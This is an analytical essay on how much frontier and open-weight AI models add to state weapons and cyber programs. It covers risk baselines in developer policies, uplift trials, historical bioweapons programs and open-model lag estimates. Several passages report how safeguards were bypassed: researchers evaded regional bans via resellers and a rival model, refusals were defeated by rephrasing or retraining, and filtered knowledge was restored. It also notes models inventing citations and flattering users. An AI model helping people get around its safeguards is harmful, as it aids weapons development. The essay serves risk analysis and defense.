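V(A) also depends on when the developer stops adding tools to A. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI systems (such as a baseline of 2023 technology) and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models already available.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses two baselines. The weapons threshold for people with basic training compares full access to the model with "2023-level online resources". The standard for deployment safeguards requires testers to show that attackers are highly unlikely to be able to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools".

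On a literal reading, Anthropic's policy could class a model as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards and still accept safeguards that stop nobody. This could happen if a model crosses the weapons threshold because it is far more helpful than the internet of 2023, and another company later publishes an open-weight model that is just as helpful. Attackers who got past Anthropic's safeguards would then gain nothing over other available tools, so the safeguards would meet the standard however easy they were to get past. There is no sign that Anthropic has applied the standard this way, but the wording allows it.

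Rules from several developers show the variety:

| Rule | Baseline | Moves as new models come out? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, weapons threshold for people with basic training | Online resources of 2023 | No |
| Anthropic, 2025, deployment safeguards | "Other available tools" | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026, novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |
| OpenAI, High threshold in biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No |
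| OpenAI, High threshold in cyber | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | Apparently |
| Amazon, weapons and cyber thresholds | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Apparently |

The Amazon entry comes from a survey by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI set its biology baseline at 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and kept that date in its 2026 governance framework. OpenAI's cyber threshold is harder to interpret, because once a competitor's model has removed a bottleneck, a second model arguably cannot remove it again.

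For states, the date of the baseline determines which alternatives count. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the world of 2023 as an example of what a weapons team would have without the model. That baseline includes the scientists a state already had in 2023, but excludes domestic and open-weight models released since then, as well as stolen copies of recent models. A developer who uses it to argue that states gain little therefore has to rely almost entirely on the expertise of the states' own scientists. Citing recent open-weight releases as well would mean changing the baseline partway through the argument.

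Uplift over the fixed date of 2023 is a poor measure of what the developer can prevent, because a weapons program denied one model in 2026 can still use the alternatives that have appeared since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could hold a developer back commercially while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

NTIA made the opposite choice in its 2024 report on open models. It counted a risk as marginal only if that risk exceeded those from comparable closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. Each added comparison makes a marginal risk harder to establish. NTIA also made the comparisons one category at a time, which would miss a new model that was unremarkable alone but useful in combination with an old one.

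### What a moving baseline hides

Invented figures show how far "risk creep" can go. Suppose that a program's expected harm is 10 units with the tools of 2023, and that ten models then come out in turn, each of which raises it by 3 units. Each model can do everything its predecessors could. The arithmetic holds for any steady climb. Writing A₀ for the tools of 2023 and A₁₀ for the tools after the tenth release:

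V(A₁₀) − V(A₀) = [V(A₁) − V(A₀)] + [V(A₂) − V(A₁)] + … + [V(A₁₀) − V(A₉)]

The left side is 30 units. Each bracket on the right is 3 units, and a developer with a moving baseline reports only its own bracket. If every developer agreed to act when its model added more than 5 units, none would act, even though expected harm had risen from 10 to 40. With the baseline fixed at 2023, the second model would be measured at 6 units and trigger the rule.

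Williams and colleagues think such a buildup is plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. The workshop paper on baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

In the steady climb, each increase appears in some company's assessment, but when two companies release equivalent models together, the increase may appear in neither company's. Suppose a program's expected harm is 10 units with neither model and 40 with either one or both. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, given the other, even though the two models together add 30 units.

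Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Similarly, zero marginal uplift from each model is not evidence that their combined uplift is low. Whether a developer may excuse itself because others would supply the same help is a separate ethical and legal question.

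Reporting both figures would avoid most of this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out part of the procedure. Its analysts break a scenario into parameters and first estimate each one for a world without large language models, using past incidents, base rates (how often such events have happened before) and expert review. They can then calculate how much risk the language models add. For a state program, an analyst would need three estimates:

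1. Expected harm with no modern AI.
2. Expected harm with every alternative the program can get, but without the developer's model.
3. Expected harm with the alternatives and the model together.

In the example of ten releases, the figures for the last developer would be 10, 37 and 40. That developer adds the increase from 37 to 40, while AI as a whole has moved the program from 10 to 40. The middle estimate is the hardest to make because it requires knowing what a secretive government has and how well that works, and there are few historical base rates for state weapons programs with access to AI. A developer may have to give a range, and a wide range would show that the claim of low uplift was mostly a guess.

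Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires some reporting of both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's own contribution is limited. If it judges the risk from such models across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern Anthropic.

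These duties apply only when the argument that states gain little from a model relies on the existence of other AI systems. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This includes the claim that states gain little because they have domestic or open-weight models. Anthropic would not need the extra disclosures or the vote to rely instead on the claim that states gain little because they have good scientists.

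## How far does a weapons program's own expertise go?

A government's own scientists are the only alternative a developer can cite without mentioning another AI system. The argument that a model adds little looks strong for chemical and biological weapons, since governments built both long before language models existed. But those governments got very different results for their money, and the reasons give some idea of what a model could add.

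### What money and staff bought

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history. It kept expanding the program in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and at its peak tens of thousands of people worked on it. The Soviet Union funded closed institutes, production plants and test sites, and used them to turn several deadly diseases, including anthrax and smallpox, into weapons.

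Iraq began serious work on biological weapons in the mid-1980s with imported equipment and a far smaller scientific staff, some of whom had trained abroad. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had produced thousands of liters of biological agents and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads, though these were crude and might not have worked well. Its chemical weapons program was much more successful, making weapons by the ton that Iraq used against Iran. South Africa's Project Coast, which started in 1981 under an army doctor, spent heavily on laboratories and front companies. It supplied poisons for assassinations but never built a biological weapon fit for battlefield use. Its director controlled the money and the information, so hardly anyone else could judge whether the science was any good.

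In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of knowledge held back bioweapons programs more than a lack of money or materials did. Microbes respond to how people handle them, so a method that works in one laboratory can fail in the next. A program advances only if the people who have made a method work can teach it to others. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from a military site to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant received the written procedures but still needed years of work and help from people who had done the job before.

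Secrecy made this kind of teaching harder, because the rules that hide a program from outsiders also keep its own scientists apart. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, did much of the Soviet biological weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts that most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion into an inner circle. People who don't know what their work is for will find it harder to notice that someone at another institute has already solved their problem.

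A model might have helped each of these programs differently. Iraq lacked specialists for some steps, and a model with broad knowledge could have covered part of the gap. The Soviet Union had the specialists but kept many of them apart. A scientist who was not allowed to consult a colleague in another closed city could have asked a model instead, but would have got only part of the colleague's help, because the model would not have known the program's secret results. South Africa's problem was largely management, which a model would probably have improved least. This is speculation, but it suggests that the number of scientists a program employs is a poor guide to how much it would gain from a model.

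Lack of skill may also not be the main reason that states that worked on biological weapons so rarely used them. The blog series *The Germy Paradox* considers a taboo and the existence of nuclear weapons as explanations alongside skill. If the taboo or nuclear weapons matter most, a model could make a program much more competent without making an attack much more likely.

### How much know-how fits into words?

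Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A baker, for example, may feel when dough is ready but be unable to describe the feeling. If tacit knowledge is most of what weapons programs lack, a language model can supply little of what they need.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, an essay published by the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the laboratory steps for producing viruses. From these they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a model can describe those elements in words. They questioned three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o, and found that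 the models gave accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory task with a dangerous virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

Other experts regard talk of AI-assisted bioterrorism as speculative, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The plant in Kazakhstan is a difficult case for Brent and McKelvey because it struggled despite having accurate instructions and trained staff. But unlike a written procedure, a model can answer questions. Someone who gets stuck can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next, which is closer to having an experienced colleague in the room. The main disagreement is over how close, and settling it would take trials in which people do the laboratory work, not just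 accurate answers in a conversation.

Whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about tacit knowledge matters less for a state program, because it already employs people with hands-on experience. It may lack knowledge from a neighboring field, but much of that is in books and papers, so the program could gain from a model either way.

### Why trials on novices say little about states

Results from novices are hard to apply to states, as Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 shows. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet.

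A good team of experts could not show a 2.53-fold uplift, however useful it found the model, because scores stop at 100 percent and a group can improve that much only if it starts below 40 percent. A team that scores 80 percent without help can improve by a quarter at most. The model might also help experts finish in a third of the time or produce four plans instead of one, but a score for the quality of a single plan would not measure either gain.

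Forecasts of the danger from novices also depend heavily on how many novices there are. Righetti models attacks by individuals and very small groups. In his main scenario, future AI raises the share of people with a science degree who could do the necessary laboratory work from about 1 percent to 11 percent. Among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, it rises from about 20 to 40 percent. He combines these figures with estimates of how many such people exist, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. In his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent.

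In Righetti's estimate, only a small part of that increase comes from people with doctorates, because he counts about 150,000 of them compared with 20 million science graduates. A government's program doesn't benefit from millions of newly capable amateurs, and its own country's police don't try to stop it. Righetti says misuse by states needs a separate analysis.

### Tests on trained scientists

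Studies with trained scientists are more relevant, and Anthropic published several in 2026. The participants work without the support of a state laboratory, but the studies can at least show what a model adds for someone who already knows the field.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately well-resourced programs develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It cited a US government report as credible evidence that secret programs exist. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to write step-by-step plans for a demanding virology task. The plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more as enough to rule out serious concern. In another exercise, experts discussed weapons ideas with the model over two days. They generally agreed that it made research faster and broader, but they also found invented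 citations, overconfidence, flattery and poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing.

The model did better on computer-based tests. It scored 0.60 on questions about creative biological engineering, where people with PhDs averaged 0.14, and 0.62 on difficult data analysis problems, where the human baseline was 0.57. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced attackers substantial help toward a catastrophe. It called the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

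The virology trial is weaker evidence about states than it looks. Its count of critical failures shows whether an expert with a model can write a finished plan at a desk, but a government laboratory can start with a flawed plan and correct it when it fails. Such a laboratory would care more about how much sooner it got a working result, which the published figure does not measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, at least a dozen experts tested the model and gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. The average number of critical failures in the virology trial was 4.3. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the same summary, reports that the model saves even experts substantial time, but that no plan from the trials combined high uplift with a good chance of working in practice.

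Anthropic judged that its next model in this class, Mythos 5, still fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, which by then required a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. But it called this judgment much less clear than before, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", the opposite of what it had said about Opus 4.6 earlier in the year.

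Anthropic went further in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic sells to the public, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", and that access to frontier models could accelerate the offensive weapons programs that several states probably maintain. This is a claim of marginal uplift, although Anthropic does not say which attackers' alternatives it considered. A company that wants to sell a model has little reason to exaggerate such a danger, except perhaps to justify safeguards that its customers dislike.

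The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic's August risk report says both that the models may give relevant attackers significant uplift and that they do not meet the threshold. This seems to be the case Mowshowitz had said Anthropic should announce openly, where a model would cross the threshold as worded before May 2026 but not the new one.

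### What the experts' ratings mean

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, explains the rating scale. A score of 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 1 means its help is like a junior specialist's. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. A 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is comparable to getting rare insights from a world-leading one.

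| Model | Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Developing weapons scenarios | At least 12 experts | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Developing biological scenarios | Biology experts | Median uplift of 2 out of 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Developing chemical scenarios | Three chemistry experts | Two ratings at the level of a knowledgeable specialist; one rating of 0 |
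| Mythos 5.1 | Planning a defense against an engineered crop disease | Five PhD biologists, each with an AI specialist | Graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists |

Nobody gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 4, which is one reason Anthropic thinks the model cannot replace top specialists. For a state program with its own scientists, though, even a 2 is a gain, because saving time lets the same staff do more, and a program like Iraq's would have needed help filling gaps in neighboring fields.

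The crop disease exercise tested whether generalists using the model could match specialists using it. Each of the five biologists had 16 hours, and independent experts graded the plans. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall than the three teams with general microbiologists, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, conclude that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems the model had missed.

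No team worked without the model, so the exercise does not show how much the model contributed, though seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. There were also only five teams, and defending a crop is a different task from building a weapon. Still, the result counts against the claim that a state with its own experts doesn't need a model, because many governments have good general biologists but few have the rarer specialists.

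The experts also found serious faults in Mythos 5.1. It made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures, overstated what its designs could do, and kept returning to the same idea however they phrased the request. It readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew enough to object caught many of the errors that other users carried forward. Anthropic's science fellows, who have technical training but are not weapons experts, produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible.

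Anthropic treats these faults as reasons to doubt that the model can replace rare experts. But they are less of an obstacle for a state program with good scientists, who can complement the model by supplying the judgment it lacks. The ratings don't show how much the model adds, because nobody measured what the same experts would have produced without it.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross Anthropic's threshold, but pointed out that this conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts. Two of the three chemists rated the model a useful specialist and the third rated it worthless, so one more opinion could change the overall assessment considerably. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not asked any third party to check its chemical and biological assessment.

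They raised another problem with a test that compares the model's biological design work with that of 57 human specialists: they estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. A government could run a model for much longer than a test budget allows, so tests like this may understate what a state would get. A state with stolen weights might do better still. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo most of the effect by further training.

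### Known weapons and new ones

In its August risk report, Anthropic presumes that AI gives well-resourced groups little help with known weapons, which they could already make, but may help them more with novel ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), mostly rejects this distinction. He argues that making a job much easier matters even for a group that could have done it anyway. He adds that "well-resourced" almost means "able to do this" by definition, so the claim amounts to saying that some people can already make such weapons.

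Iraq's biological weapons program supports him. It had a state budget, foreign-trained scientists and years to work, but its munitions were still poor. Iraq's chemical program fits Anthropic's presumption much better. A government that has already made and used a chemical weapon probably needs little advice on making it again, though advice might still save staff or time.

Anthropic also gives rough odds for novel weapons. For each possible attacker, it puts the chance of a serious attempt at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives odds between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single attacker. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's estimate for the chance of an attempt is too low for large nations, and points out that the chance of success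 depends on how much help AI gives.

Both objections matter more for states than for anyone else. For a government that is already trying, the first factor is 1, and Anthropic's high figures give 1 in 50 for that government alone. If a model doubled the program's chance of success, the figure would rise to 1 in 25. Existing secret programs may be working on known diseases, in which case these odds do not apply to them. But the calculation shows how much Anthropic's low estimate depends on assuming that few attackers will try.

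### Five groups of scientists who wanted help

The best evidence that trained scientists want a model's help is that some have evaded restrictions to get it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. In all five, they got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries, and four cases had some tie to a government. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions. It described the people as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm.

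| Research | Tie to a government | Concealment | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Platform that disguised users' location | Filter blocked the grant application; later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | None disclosed | US servers and an anonymous email account | Planning, data analysis and editing, from weaker models |
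| Immune evasion in the smallpox family of viruses | State-associated laboratory | Reseller with more than a dozen customers | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms, mainly for medicines | State-supported research program | Evasion of the regional ban | A catalog of toxins and software for designing new ones |
| Redesigning toxins | National research program | Vague descriptions in progress reports, at the researcher's request | Design work and report writing |

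The case with the military institute began in May 2026, when Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. In this case, it would have made the virus more harmful. The text suggested that civilian researchers were running the project, but they intended to do the work at the military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

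The platform's developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude helped edit documents describing results from the virus research, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but that a military institution doing such research was concerning (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). The same experiments could help produce a vaccine.

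Two outside experts who read Anthropic's report before publication were less cautious. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defense, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both experts assume an intent that Anthropic says it could not establish. Weber's interpretation seems to depend partly on his view that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. That is a reason to suspect a military laboratory in one of those countries, but Anthropic did not say where any of the five groups worked.

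Whatever their purpose, these scientists had training and institutional backing, and some had specialized laboratories. They or their suppliers still used resellers, disguised locations and throwaway accounts to reach a foreign model, so they evidently thought it would be of some use despite their own expertise. This is evidence against the claim that a model gives trained scientists no help, but it does not show how much help they get. Some may have used Claude only because it was the most convenient tool for writing.

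Much of the help was with writing and planning. An experienced virologist can draft a grant application alone, and the gain from having Claude do it in an hour depends on what limits the laboratory. Faster paperwork changes little if the limit is animal experiments or space in a secure facility, but the gain could be considerable if the limit is the time of a few senior scientists. Anthropic judged the help in the bird flu case limited, mainly because its filters had confined the researcher to weaker models. Across all the cases it had seen, the help ranged from organizing documents to speeding up the research itself.

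In the two toxin cases, the filters mostly let the work through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, but these researchers were experts designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. The filters therefore gave little protection against the kind of user a state program employs, even on a product Anthropic could monitor.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. From the outside, a weapons program that used a model carefully would look much like the civilian work. Asking the scientists might not help either, since most of Biopreparat's staff would have sincerely but wrongly said that their work was basic or defensive.

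## How close are domestic and open-weight models to the frontier?

Anyone with enough chips can run standard tests on an open-weight model, which nobody can do with a secret program's scientists. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Testers usually express the result as a lag. A model with a six-month lag does about as well as the best models from six months earlier.

### Estimates of the lag

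Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a spring 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the US frontier. The memo gives no method, but the figure is consistent with a measurement from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

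CAISI borrows its method from educational testing. Each AI model i gets an ability θᵢ, each task j gets a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task one time in five, GPT-5.5 would solve it nearly four times in five.

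DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The company had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But it cautions that outside companies may host open models badly, making them look worse than they are.

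The research institute Epoch AI estimated a smaller gap in May. On its index of general ability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap is eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had estimated a three-month gap the previous October.

Cyber has had the most attention since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model from June. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research based on 291 tasks. The most recent figure comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models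 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which uses Epoch's cyber index.

| Source | Models behind the frontier | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Covino, spring 2026 | China's AI ecosystem | General | 7 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
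| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber rows do not form a single trend, because the October figure comes from a different test than AISI's. AISI's own series shows the gap narrowing from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. By mid-October, when Lee and Barry published, Mythos Preview was six months old. The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model,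 so a government choosing a tool will usually face a longer lag than the one at release.

The late-2026 releases look even closer to the frontier on general measures. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model had scored 55 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, against 66.4 percent for Opus 5.5, though DeepSeek's example is a reason to discount results on benchmarks that a developer chose itself.

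The frontier then moved again within days, when the new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October issue, so one upgrade raised the score by as much as the average gap in the spring. A government that distrusts Chinese software can instead download two other open-weight models from late 2026, Mistral's Large 4 from France and Amazon's Ergo from the United States.

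### Why a weapons or cyber gap can be larger

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. Axios reacted with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at building web pages. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 and 59 for the two leaders, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

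A week later, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint cyber evaluation. It included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The US models gained full control over what the target software does, the most severe result, on about 20 of 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with nobody defending it.

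GLM-5.2 shows the same unevenness across CAISI's tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking competition problems | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

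This is partly because the first two tests are too easy. Under CAISI's formula, if one model solves 99 percent of the tasks, a rival with 14 times its odds of success would solve 99.9 percent, a difference hardly anyone would notice. An index that includes many easy tests makes models look closer than they are on hard tasks.

Small differences in per-step reliability also matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 30 steps in a row about 21 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time. This fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and closer to seven in the simulated networks, though AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks.

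A developer's priorities also affect what a model can do. Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so its high general score may be weak evidence of its hacking ability. But if a program's bottleneck is reading papers or writing routine software, an open model may already be as good as any other at that step, which would support the low-uplift argument.

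### Biology and the worst case

These evaluations give no estimates for biological weapons comparable to those for cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but it did not grade whether the answers were correct. AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that frontier models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and cites outside data showing that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. If biology follows the general pattern, open models would reach that level within a year of the closed ones. But if Anthropic was right in August that Fable 5 could give a weapons developer capabilities available nowhere else, open models had not yet caught up in the capabilities that matter for weapons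 development.

Testing an open model as released is not enough, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold, and was at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology.

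Few governments could match OpenAI's engineers at this kind of training, so their work was a demanding test of what most states could do with the model. But a weapons laboratory could train it on unpublished experimental results, which OpenAI presumably did not have. The reassuring result also covers a model that states no longer have any reason to choose, because gpt-oss scored 141 on Epoch's index and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

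Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable at hacking. Fasano and colleagues later used simple methods to get around the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. That result comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers also met few refusals from earlier open models. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The exact rate hardly matters for a state, which can retrain the model to stop refusing.

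Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They filtered out text relevant to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on as much as 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models held up against this training far better than models with safeguards added afterward, and they lost no unrelated skills.

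That is a serious obstacle for a novice but a smaller one for a state, because 300 million tokens is roughly two thousand books, and a government with a biology program can collect that many. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question, and a weapons laboratory has its own documents to supply. Filtering is even less promising for cyber, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming skill that customers want.

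### What it takes to run one's own model

Running an open-weight model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so one working copy needs three standard eight-chip servers. Most governments could afford that, and a Chinese program would not need Nvidia's chips, since TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for the model on its own chips. Running hundreds of copies around the clock would be harder, especially outside the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China has received about 10 percent, and all other countries together about 18 percent.

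Open-weight models are cheap to run once the hardware is in place. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against about $85 with the closed models in the comparison. A thousand runs with DeepSeek's model would cost less than $1,200.

So a state might be able to make up for an older model by using more tokens on each task. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the length of the hacking tasks it could handle, measured by how long they take a person, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the lag. But a rival with the frontier model could also use more tokens, and the gain may not carry over to open models.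 On AISI's network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

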